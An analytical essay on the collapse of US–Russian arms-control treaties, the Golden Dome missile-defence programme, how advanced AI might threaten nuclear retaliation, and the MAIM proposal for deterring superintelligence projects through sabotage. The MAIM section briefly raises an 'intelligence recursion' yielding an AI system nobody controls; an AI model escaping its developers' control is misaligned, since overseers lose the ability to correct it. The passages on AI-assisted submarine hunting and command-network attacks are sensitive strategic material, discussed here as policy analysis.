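On 14 June Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty it had signed with the United States in January 1993. START II would have limited each side to 3,000–3,500 warheads and banned ICBMs that carry more than one warhead, the weapons that make a first strike most rewarding. The Senate had approved it in 1996. The Russian parliament delayed its approval until April 2000, partly in protest at American bombing in Iraq and Kosovo, and made it conditional on the survival of the ABM Treaty and on Senate approval of the 1997 agreements.

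In a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002), the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that the United States had refused to ratify START II. In fact, the Senate had accepted the original treaty but not the later agreements that Russia had attached to it.

Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, considered Russia's announcement more symbolic than substantive, because START II had never taken effect. Bush and Putin had also signed a new treaty in Moscow on 24 May, under which each country would cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 2012.

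The Moscow treaty set a lower total but dropped the ban on multi-warhead ICBMs. The United States retired Peacekeeper, its ten-warhead ICBM, by 2005. In 2014 Russia still had about 118 ICBMs that could carry several warheads each, some 850 in all. Russia kept these missiles partly because of the American withdrawal, though its parliament had been reluctant to give them up long before 2002. Withdrawal ended any chance that the ban would take effect.

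### What the United States built

Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote the day after the withdrawal that he was fully confident it would not cause an arms race with Russia. Work was about to start on interceptor silos at Fort Greely in Alaska, and the Pentagon planned to have five usable interceptors there by September 2004. By 2026 the United States had 44 ground-based interceptors, in Alaska and California.

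The rocket carries a small vehicle into space, meant to destroy a warhead by colliding with it. This avoids the blackout that Nike Zeus's nuclear explosions would have caused, but the interceptor still has to find the warhead among decoys that travel just as fast. In tests it has hit its target a little over half the time. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (October 2026) objects that the Pentagon scripted these tests to succeed and did not include several warheads at once or sophisticated decoys.

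If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of a hit and misses are independent, firing four at each warhead would stop it about 96 per cent of the time. At four per warhead, 44 interceptors could be enough for eleven warheads. But misses may not be independent, because a decoy that fools one interceptor could fool all four. The critics also think North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 ICBMs with several warheads each.

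The ABM Treaty allowed 100 interceptors at one site, more than twice as many as the United States built in the 24 years after leaving it. The treaty still prohibited the American system, because Article I banned any defence of the whole country and Alaska was not a permitted site. But Russia might have accepted an amendment allowing a small national system, and the United States could have tested whether it would before withdrawing.

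Bush wanted more freedom than such an amendment would have given him. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the Missile Defense Agency, said that withdrawal would also let the Pentagon test new sensors, including a radar at sea, and work with allies. In 2020 the United States conducted a kind of test that Articles V and VI had banned, hitting a target resembling an ICBM with an SM-3 interceptor originally designed to stop shorter-range missiles.

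### What Russia and China built in response

According to the Congressional Research Service, Russian officials came to see American missile defence as an open-ended programme that might one day undermine Russia's ability to retaliate. They asked for legally binding guarantees that the United States would not aim it at Russian forces, but did not get them. Attempts under three American presidents to build a joint system with Russia also failed.

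In 2010 the United States and Russia signed New START, which limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russian negotiators got a sentence in the preamble about the "interrelationship" between offensive and defensive weapons, but when the Senate approved the treaty, it stated that New START did not restrict American missile defences.

In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons and blamed the American withdrawal for them. They included a warhead that glides and turns inside the atmosphere, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Each avoids the predictable path through space that the ground-based interceptors depend on. These weapons are the best evidence that ending the treaty encouraged Russia to develop new weapons, because their expensive and unusual designs make most sense as ways around a defence.

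They are weak evidence that Russia needed them. Even if all 44 interceptors had worked perfectly, they would have stopped less than 3 per cent of the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed Russia to deploy. Putin had said in 2001 that Russia could already get through missile defences.

China had more reason to worry. It had about 250 warheads in 2015 and about 600 in early 2026, and the Pentagon expects 1,000 by 2030, according to *What comes after New START?* (2026) from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. If a tenth of China's arsenal had survived an American first strike in 2015, it would have had 25 warheads left, few enough for 44 perfect interceptors to stop. A tenth would be 60 warheads now and 100 in 2030. Many Chinese warheads cannot reach the United States, so the number that could have struck back in 2015 was even smaller.

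A rival explanation is that Russia and China expanded their forces for their own purposes. *Three Truths About the End of New START*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues this on the evidence that the United States held back while its rivals expanded their arsenals. Since 2010 China has increased its ICBMs by 88 per cent and its intermediate-range missiles by 635 per cent, and Russia has increased its submarine-launched missiles by about 20 per cent. The United States has cut its ICBMs by 11 per cent and its submarine-launched missiles by 17 per cent. CSIS sees Russia's and China's growing reliance on nuclear weapons as a way to intimidate American allies.

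These figures show that the United States did not provoke the build-ups by adding missiles. The build-ups could still be a reaction to its defences, which grew in the same years, or to its accurate conventional weapons. Most of China's new intermediate-range missiles cannot reach the continental United States, so the need to defeat interceptors in Alaska cannot explain them. Regional ambitions explain them better. American defences are a more plausible reason for the growth in Chinese ICBMs, although China's leaders have not said how many they want or why.

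The timing also counts against a simple action-reaction account. American and Russian arsenals kept shrinking for more than a decade after the treaty ended, and New START brought deployed forces to levels last seen in the 1960s. Wolfowitz's prediction therefore held for years. Relations with Russia then worsened for reasons that had little to do with interceptors, chiefly its war in Ukraine.

The Russian and Chinese governments seem more concerned about future American defences than about the current ones, just as American planners in the 1960s worried about future Soviet defences. Since 2002 there has been no agreed limit on American defences, so Russian and Chinese planners have had to guess what the United States might build.

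### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defence of the United States against missile attack by any country, including Russia and China. The programme, which he later named Golden Dome, would put interceptors on satellites as well as on land and at sea. The War on the Rocks critics estimate that the United States had already spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades.

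Estimates of what Golden Dome will cost range from $175 billion to $2.4 trillion. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs it, gives the official figure. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which provides Congress with nonpartisan analysis, and Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, have made their own estimates:

| Who and when | Estimate | What it covers |
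|---|---|---|
| Trump, May 2025 | $175 billion | The whole programme |
| CBO, 2025 | Up to $542 billion | Space-based parts only, over 20 years |
| Guetlein, March 2026 | $185 billion | The whole programme, over 10 years |
| CBO, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | A system that broadly meets Trump's order, over 20 years |
| Harrison | $250 billion to $2.4 trillion | Depends mainly on the number of space-based interceptors |

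Guetlein says that outside analysts do not know his design and are multiplying the cost of old systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). But the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on the design. The CBO infers that the Pentagon either plans a smaller system than Trump ordered or expects other budgets to pay for part of it.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) attributes about 60 per cent of its total to interceptors in orbit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the CBO assumed 7,800 armed satellites, which together could engage up to ten ICBMs launched at almost the same time. A satellite in low orbit keeps moving and can reach a missile only if it is nearby during the missile's boost phase, which lasts less than three minutes for modern solid-fuel missiles.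 Most of the satellites would be out of range at any given moment.

Each satellite would cost about $22 million and last five years. A full set would cost $172 billion, and the United States would need four sets over 20 years. With other expenses, the orbital layer would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at once. A rival could exceed its capacity by launching an eleventh missile from the same area, at a tiny fraction of that price. The layer therefore fails Nitze's condition on cost, and the satellites would probably fail his condition on survival too.

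The CBO's design also includes 180 large interceptors at three sites, 192 smaller ones at four more and 35 regional sites. The system could fully engage an attack by North Korea or a small attack by Russia or China, but a full-scale attack by Russia or China would overwhelm it. The CBO considers the strategic consequences unclear because they depend on how capable a rival believes the defence to be and how that rival responds.

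In September 2026 Guetlein described a much more modest first stage, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028 the Pentagon would connect its existing systems to protect against an attack by a smaller hostile state or against a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack meant to kill American leaders before they can order retaliation. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as lasers.

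Protecting leaders, like protecting missile silos, could improve crisis stability, because an attacker gains less from a surprise strike if someone survives to order a reply. But the sensors and interceptors could also help to stop a retaliation weakened by a first strike, a problem that McNamara's light system had also raised. A Russian or Chinese planner would see this capability alongside the president's order to defend the whole country.

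The programme's future was uncertain at the end of 2026. Guetlein announced in August that twelve companies had passed the first tests of parts for space-based interceptors, and flight tests were due in 2027. But the Pentagon later dropped SpaceX and several other companies from parts of the competition, according to *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that relays Bloomberg's reporting. Guetlein said he would not go ahead with the space-based interceptors if they proved unaffordable.

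Congress had provided about $23 billion for the programme by April. The Pentagon asked for another $17.5 billion for 2027, but 98 per cent of it depended on a separate budget bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program*. In September the Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, indicated that Congress was unlikely to provide this money. Democrats, who had already questioned the programme's cost and purpose, were due to take control of Congress in January 2027.

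### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since the ABM Treaty took effect in 1972, no treaty limited the number of American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons or the defences against them. Putin had suspended Russia's participation in 2023, but in September 2025 he offered to observe the numerical limits for another year, without inspections. Trump at first seemed interested, but on the day the treaty expired he called for a "new, improved and modernized Treaty".

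Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend New START mainly to the war in Ukraine and to US worries that China's build-up had made the US arsenal too small. The United States wants the next agreement to include China and cover every Russian warhead, not only the deployed long-range ones. China refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States, which has about 3,700 warheads, and Russia, which has about 4,300. Russia wants any wider agreement to include Britain and France.

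In May 2025 Russia and China jointly accused the United States of using Golden Dome to undermine their ability to retaliate. Neither has much to fear from the existing 44 interceptors, but both worry about what might follow, especially weapons in space. CISAC's analysis concludes that Trump would probably have to discuss the scale, pace and types of interceptor in Golden Dome to get them to negotiate. During his first term the Pentagon ruled out any limit on defences against smaller states, and his aims have since grown.

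Without New START, the United States could roughly double its deployed warheads by loading more onto existing missiles, according to a former Pentagon official quoted by CSIS. CSIS doubts that the United States needs a massive build-up or that Russia could easily expand its launchers on a large scale. Neither country has to start an arms race now, but both have lost the treaty's limit and the inspections that let each see what the other was doing.

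The current positions resemble those of 1971, when Moscow wanted to limit defences and Washington wanted to limit missiles. Golden Dome might therefore become a bargaining chip, as Safeguard did, but Russia and China can see that the next Congress may not fund space-based interceptors.

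## Advanced AI as a threat to nuclear retaliation

Golden Dome would weaken a rival's retaliation by stopping warheads in flight, and advanced AI could make that easier. AI could also help an attacker find the rival's missiles before launch, or cut them off from the leaders who would order a reply. The case for restraining AI comes closest here to the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty, because a country that stops fearing retaliation has more reason to strike first.

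Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined these routes in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* They explained their reasoning that November in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. They think that countries will probably keep the ability to retaliate, but that efforts to protect it could make the world more dangerous.

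### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but only low-frequency sound travels far. Modern submarines make very little noise, and commercial shipping is making the oceans louder. Submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other.

AI might help find submarines by combining signals that reveal little separately. It could compare sonar recordings with readings from magnetic sensors, which respond to steel hulls, and with satellite radar, which might detect a submerged vessel's faint wake. Underwater drones could collect more data. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, Chinese analysts have discussed using shoals of drones to follow American missile submarines through narrow passages.

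But the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and most underwater drones have little endurance. Some would have to operate in waters that the rival patrols. The rival could also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or send out drones that imitate one. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable retaliatory force for at least 20 years. An attacker would also have to find all the submarines at once. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, the same number country B had left to fire back in the earlier example.

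Missiles on trucks, which Russia and China use, are easier to find than submarines. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is already good at sorting images. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives other countries pictures for training AI to recognize them. Outsiders do not know how well any country can track launchers today.

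An attacker who knows roughly where a mobile launcher is could bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads. Suppose the launcher can drive in any direction at 60 kilometres an hour, and a warhead arrives an hour after a satellite last photographed the launcher. The launcher could then be anywhere in an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. If AI eliminates the half hour that analysts spent on the image, the area shrinks to about 2,800 square kilometres, and the attacker needs only a quarter as many warheads. But doubling the launcher's speed would restore the original area. The defender can also hide launchers in tunnels, stretch netting over roads, build decoy trucks or, in a crisis, attack the satellites.

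### Better interception

AI could help missile defences deal with decoys, which defeated Nike Zeus, because telling them from real warheads is partly pattern recognition. Software could combine data from many sensors to pick out the warheads and predict their paths faster. AI might also help engineers design lighter, more agile interceptors.

However, the software has to learn from examples, and the rival controls most of them. Russia or China could hide its best decoys, or run misleading missile tests so that American software learned the wrong differences between warheads and decoys. Better software would also do little to change the most expensive part of Golden Dome, the interceptors in orbit, because an interceptor still has to be near a missile to hit it. A rival would have years to respond while the United States built the system.

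### Disrupting command systems

Leaders depend on satellites, radars, bunkers and radio links to learn of an attack and order a reply. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in the American network, and the Modern War Institute essay puts the total above 250. AI could help hackers disable early warning or delay an order, which would give an attacker more time to find the remaining missiles. Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to weaken retaliation, and the hardest to assess. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) lists disruption of command systems among the threats that American government groups and national laboratories now study.

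The United States is also interested in "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop missiles before they take off. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a June 2026 article based on government documents and contracts, reports that the military is increasingly using AI in the systems that predict a launch. Planners present these operations as a way to prevent an enemy's first strike, but the same operations could equally prevent its retaliation.

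An attacker cannot rehearse on a rival's real network, because an intrusion could look like the start of a nuclear war. It would have to practise on a model built from whatever it knew about some of the rival's most secret systems. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Silencing the leadership would not necessarily prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, which would pass launch authority downwards if an attack cut off the leadership. In 2022 North Korea said it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. These arrangements help preserve the ability to retaliate, but they also make a mistaken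 launch more likely.

### Could AI end mutual vulnerability?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, think advanced AI could threaten countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they discuss "superweapons" that AI might make possible. Some, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a rival's infrastructure, would give a country great advantages without affecting nuclear deterrence. Others would give it a "strategic monopoly", complete dominance over rivals that could no longer retaliate. The paper's examples include a way to find submarines anywhere in the ocean, a way to pinpoint every mobile launcher, and an effective missile defence.

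Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain how any of these weapons would overcome the obstacles above. Their stronger argument is that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would accelerate all military research. A country might then acquire several such weapons, including some that nobody has imagined, before its rivals could respond to one. Pimpale (2026) likewise warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could remove the near-certainty of retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues add that rivals who feared this might attack first. They propose that states deter any bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

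The political scientist James Fearon argues against the view that advanced AI would threaten nuclear retaliation in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He stresses that many things would have to go right in a disarming strike, which nobody could test beforehand. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable and none with a backup, the chance of all of them working would be about 37 per cent. Better AI might improve the plan, but carrying it out would still depend on missiles, sensors and people.

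Fearon also argues that some limits apply no matter how intelligent the system is. If a general chooses a plan by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the choice before the general gives the order. A rival without its own advanced AI could also respond in many ways, such as adding decoys, smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, or hiding missile submarines in a large lake like Baikal. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he doubts nuclear weapons would then be among the five worst problems.

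Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further than Fearon, arguing that it may be impossible for any computer to combine sensor data well enough to find every weapon. Winter-Levy is unsure whether he would go that far. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* also describes Geist's view that AI may improve deception, acting as a "fog of war machine" that keeps weapons hidden. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase for the danger that leaders who cannot tell what is happening may misjudge an attack. Both could be right, because confusion protects the weapons but also makes a false alarm harder to recognise.

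Fearon's argument is convincing if AI improves gradually but weaker if it improves suddenly, because most of his countermeasures take time. He says his case does not depend much on when more capable AI arrives. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the pace could matter a great deal, and that a leap from below human ability to far above it within months might open a "window of vulnerability" before rivals adapted. In July 2026 leading technologists warned that they could be close to automating AI research, according to Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). Armed forces would still have to build, test and learn to use new weapons, which takes much longer than writing software. But a program that found launchers in images a country already collected would need no new hardware, and the rival might not know it existed.

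### Applying the 1960s test

In the 1960s, critics of missile defence asked whether it would reward striking first and whether the other side could cancel it cheaply. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the AI race, helps with the first of these. Let *p* be the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, *V* the gain if it does, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of attacking. A strike pays when

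*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* > 0, or *V* > (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

Leaving out the cost of the attack, a strike with a 50 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the gain from success is larger than the loss from failure. At 90 per cent, the gain must be more than a ninth of the loss. If failure means losing most of a country's large cities, even a ninth of that loss is more than almost any government could hope to gain. AI that raised the chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent would therefore give leaders little reason to attack outside a crisis.

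The formula assumes that a country is safe if it waits. In a crisis, though, its leaders might see a chance, *q*, that the rival is about to attack and do the same damage, *D*. Even with nothing to gain, they would then suffer less on average by striking first if *q* were greater than 1 − *p*. With a 50 per cent chance of success, they would strike only if they thought an attack more likely than not. With a 90 per cent chance, they would strike if they put the likelihood of an attack just above 10 per cent. AI could therefore weaken crisis stability well before it made an unprovoked attack attractive. Fearon also considers mutual fear in a crisis a more likely danger than a planned strike.

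These calculations depend on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same volume, points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

The rival's ability to cancel the advantage depends on cost and on whether it notices the threat in time:

| Threat | Cheap responses | Warning the rival might get |
|---|---|---|
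| Finding mobile launchers | Netting, decoys, faster driving | Little, if new software uses existing images |
| Finding submarines | Decoys, jamming, patrols near home | Large networks of sensors and drones |
| Better interception | Decoys, more warheads, other ways to deliver them | New interceptors, radars and satellites |
| Disrupting command systems | Isolated networks, backup links, standing orders to retaliate | Perhaps none before the attack |

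By this test, AI-assisted interception looks much like the ABM systems of the 1960s, since it would be slow to build, easy to see and fairly cheap to defeat. Software for tracking launchers or entering command networks is more worrying because a rival cannot respond if it has not noticed the software. The rival might take precautions anyway, and some would be dangerous. Faster launchers have more accidents, and a government that lets junior officers fire in case it loses contact with them is more likely to start a war by mistake.

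People also disagree about how much of a rival's force an attacker would need to destroy. Most academic theorists think that finding 90 per cent of it would change little, because the remaining weapons could still devastate the attacker. The American government has long followed a policy of damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view even an imperfect tracking system is worth having, so the United States would be reluctant to give one up.

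### Limits on particular military uses

This argument supports limits on the military uses of AI that threaten retaliation, and these would be much narrower than limits on AI models. They could cover tracking systems, interceptors and attacks on command networks while leaving companies free to train any model. The ABM Treaty similarly restricted interceptors and their radars but not the computers engineers used to design them.

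So far governments have mostly addressed a different danger, that a machine might decide to launch. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders declared that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* calls only a starting point. Perry World House observes that governments find it easy to disavow launches by algorithm but have made no formal commitments to rule them out. In Arms Control Today, Daryl Kimball proposes a formal pledge by the main nuclear powers and automatic "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. These measures would reduce the risk of accidental war but would not stop a country from using AI to hunt its rival's submarines.

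Limits based on the reasoning behind the 1972 treaty might bar large sensor networks from waters where a rival's missile submarines patrol and ban hacking of nuclear command networks. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that governments might agree not to tamper with AI in each other's nuclear systems, because tampering could damage the safeguards that keep the AI under control.

Satellites and other sensors could help check limits on interceptors and large drone fleets, much as they did with ABM radars. No satellite could detect software that finds launchers in stored photographs, so the capability most likely to surprise a rival would also be the hardest to limit. Countries would have to protect themselves against it with decoys and better concealment.

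Perry World House is more hopeful about narrow agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to remain useful for years. Much of the technology also comes from private companies, so some testing standards are already public and easier to write into an agreement than secret military practices.

Governments would have to accept more under limits on tracking than under the ABM Treaty, which left both countries free to hunt each other's submarines. Some precautions need no agreement. Lalwani recommends that governments check their own nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, and that officials be careful with claims about AI wonder weapons, because such claims could frighten rivals into building more nuclear weapons.

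## Agreeing not to shield data centres from sabotage

Limits on particular military uses would leave companies free to train any AI model. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, rival governments would be ready to sabotage the training itself if one state tried to become the only one with superintelligence.

To keep sabotage possible, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach "formal understandings" not to fortify the large data centres where companies train and run AI models. They cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent because the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to leave something valuable undefended.

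Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that mutual vulnerability in AI already exists, even without an agreement, because the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies also have poor security. A state could escape this vulnerability by burying or dispersing its data centres, but that would cost a great deal and delay the project.

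Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. This could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. It could also produce a system that nobody controls, which would alarm even the developer's allies.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that states build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. States would agree on how to tell a dangerous project from ordinary commercial use, and allow inspections, to avoid attacks on data centres that only run chatbots.

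### Comparing MAIM with the 1972 treaty

| | ABM Treaty | MAIM | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared event | A nuclear first strike | One state's bid for sole control of superintelligence | A bid for control can look like ordinary AI development |
| What stays exposed | Cities | Large data centres | A city threatens nobody, but a rival may fear what a data centre produces |
| What each side gives up | Interceptors and their radars | Burying or hardening data centres | Owners also protect data centres against fire and crime |
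| What discourages each side | Retaliation | Sabotage | Retaliation comes after the feared event, and sabotage must come before it |

Most of the trouble with MAIM comes from how its timing differs from that of nuclear deterrence. A government with missiles on submarines can wait until enemy warheads have landed before it decides to retaliate. Under MAIM, a government that waits until its rival has superintelligence may no longer be able to do anything about it. It has to act on a forecast, so it must detect the danger early and judge it correctly.

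Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. By this reasoning, a data centre is more like a missile silo than a city, because it is what a rival would want to destroy in a surprise attack. Critics of missile defence in the 1960s wanted silos to survive such an attack.

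Data centres also differ from missile silos. A general who fears losing his missiles can fire them within minutes, but nobody can launch a half-trained AI model. Its owner could still rush the training, hide the work or attack the rival's data centres first, and any of these would make the rivalry more dangerous.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work. They find that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear line that an attacker must not cross, visible warning, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: a retaliatory force that survives, retaliation that succeeds, and a low risk of owners losing control of their weapons.

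Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these features do not matter because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. A state might abandon a project because it expected sabotage, even if it could never find out who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and say they used the parallel with nuclear deterrence mainly to explain the idea. Their reply addresses the points about attribution and retaliation, but it also makes the ABM Treaty a weaker precedent, because the treaty protected each side's ability to retaliate, while an agreement on data centres would protect each side's ability to sabotage the other.

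### Three claims

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), later broke the argument into three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. To keep things simple he assumed that the United States leads in AI and China considers sabotage:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has comparable AI.
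2. China will therefore sabotage American AI projects, delaying them by at least six months.
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 per cent, the second about 60 per cent if the first is true, and the third about 60 per cent if the first two are true. The probability that all three are true is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how an argument can look plausible at each step and still probably fail.

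The 25 per cent is the chance that MAIM will happen. On the separate question of whether governments should try to bring it about, Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that becomes nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence without interference. The choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how far extra time would help people learn to control superintelligence, and how one values a future shared with China against one dominated by the United States.

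### Whether rivals would expect a decisive gap

A government has no reason to risk war over a small gap in AI capabilities. Wildeford and Delaney doubted in 2025 that a large gap would open up, since American progress had been fairly steady and China was only about six months behind. China could probably also steal an advanced model, and its nuclear weapons might deter an attack even if it fell further behind in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that once AI systems do the research, a lead of a few months could become a huge difference in ability. Most AI companies plan to automate their research, and Hendrycks and Khoja say governments cannot base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong about what will follow.

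Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to test discoveries and factories would still have to make products, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and think putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

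If Chinese leaders see it that way, MAIM is not deterring the United States now. Delaney thinks China's awareness will grow as AI improves, but he notes that many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and so might be caught by surprise.

According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), foreign governments might become extremely worried about a decisive American advantage, and be tempted to start a war to prevent it, even if nobody knew whether such an advantage was possible. The claim about a decisive gap is therefore about what leaders believe, and they could overestimate or underestimate the gap.

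### Whether they would see it coming

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made the most detailed case that they might not, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He describes four difficulties:

- **Misleading measures.** Governments can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms can produce sudden progress without many more of either. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model, R1, that it had developed for much less money than leading American ones.
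- **Speed.** A company might make a breakthrough before its rivals' intelligence services understood what had happened.
- **Many developers.** At least a dozen American companies work on the most advanced models, often at several sites.
- **Spying.** The same intelligence that reassures a government can help it copy its rival's work. Each side therefore has reason to hide its progress or spread false information about it.

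Arnold worries that a government might miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. For example, if the United States saw China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, it might conclude that China was racing ahead and begin sabotage. Each government might also attack early because it feared that the other was about to.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information would be dangerous, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. They also think there would be time to react, since most forecasts put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months or years. Their reply is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that governments could tell when to act.

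*Refining MAIM*, a 2025 essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a rival who waits for fully automated research before acting has almost no margin for error. Companies automate research gradually, as their models take over more of the work, so a rival may never find one step that justifies an attack. Developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign governments know less than they do.

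Abecassis also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. But without inspections, a state cannot detect the activity it wants to punish, so its threat is not credible. It could threaten other targets until its rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, and the rival might refuse.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyber attack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The example shows that vague threats can deter, but a government would notice a national blackout at once, whereas it might not notice when AI systems in a rival's data centre took over the last part of the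 research.

Abecassis would rather restrict something easier to see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or how many can be kept in one place. That would resemble the ABM Treaty's limits on large radars. It would also stop companies much earlier and delay some of AI's benefits, so governments would have to accept more than Hendrycks and colleagues ask.

### Whether they could and would act

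Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that the United States or China could attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that a company could rebuild a data centre or move its work elsewhere. Abecassis took part in exercises simulating an AI race between the two countries. The two sides often sabotaged each other, which slowed both down, but he never saw it stop either one. He admits this is a small sample.

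A delay could still be useful if it gave the other country time to catch up or negotiate. Delaney also points out that China might only need to make the United States doubt that its AI systems were free of tampering, since commanders would then hesitate to use them.

The same RAND paper describes a problem that nuclear deterrence did not have. A state that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, but a state whose superintelligence project is sabotaged loses the project, which it would also have lost by giving it up voluntarily. If there is some chance that the sabotage will fail, trying may seem better than stopping.

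Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If it ignored smaller attacks and kept fortifying its data centres, its rivals would have clear evidence of hostile intentions and could justify going further. Abecassis thinks deterrence would probably depend on such wider threats, because a government that believes it is competing for world dominance would accept the risk of delay alone. But attacks that went beyond AI projects would carry a much greater risk of war.

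A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that a decisive prize encourages both countries to race. If only the winner gains but everyone shares the risk of disaster, either country may keep developing a system it considers unsafe. Delaney's first claim therefore weakens his third, because the more power superintelligence seems to offer, the less willing the United States will be to back down.

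China would also have to risk American retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyber attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which would have seemed absurd in 1930. Hendrycks, Khoja and Delaney expect a government to begin with limited attacks, which would show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate.

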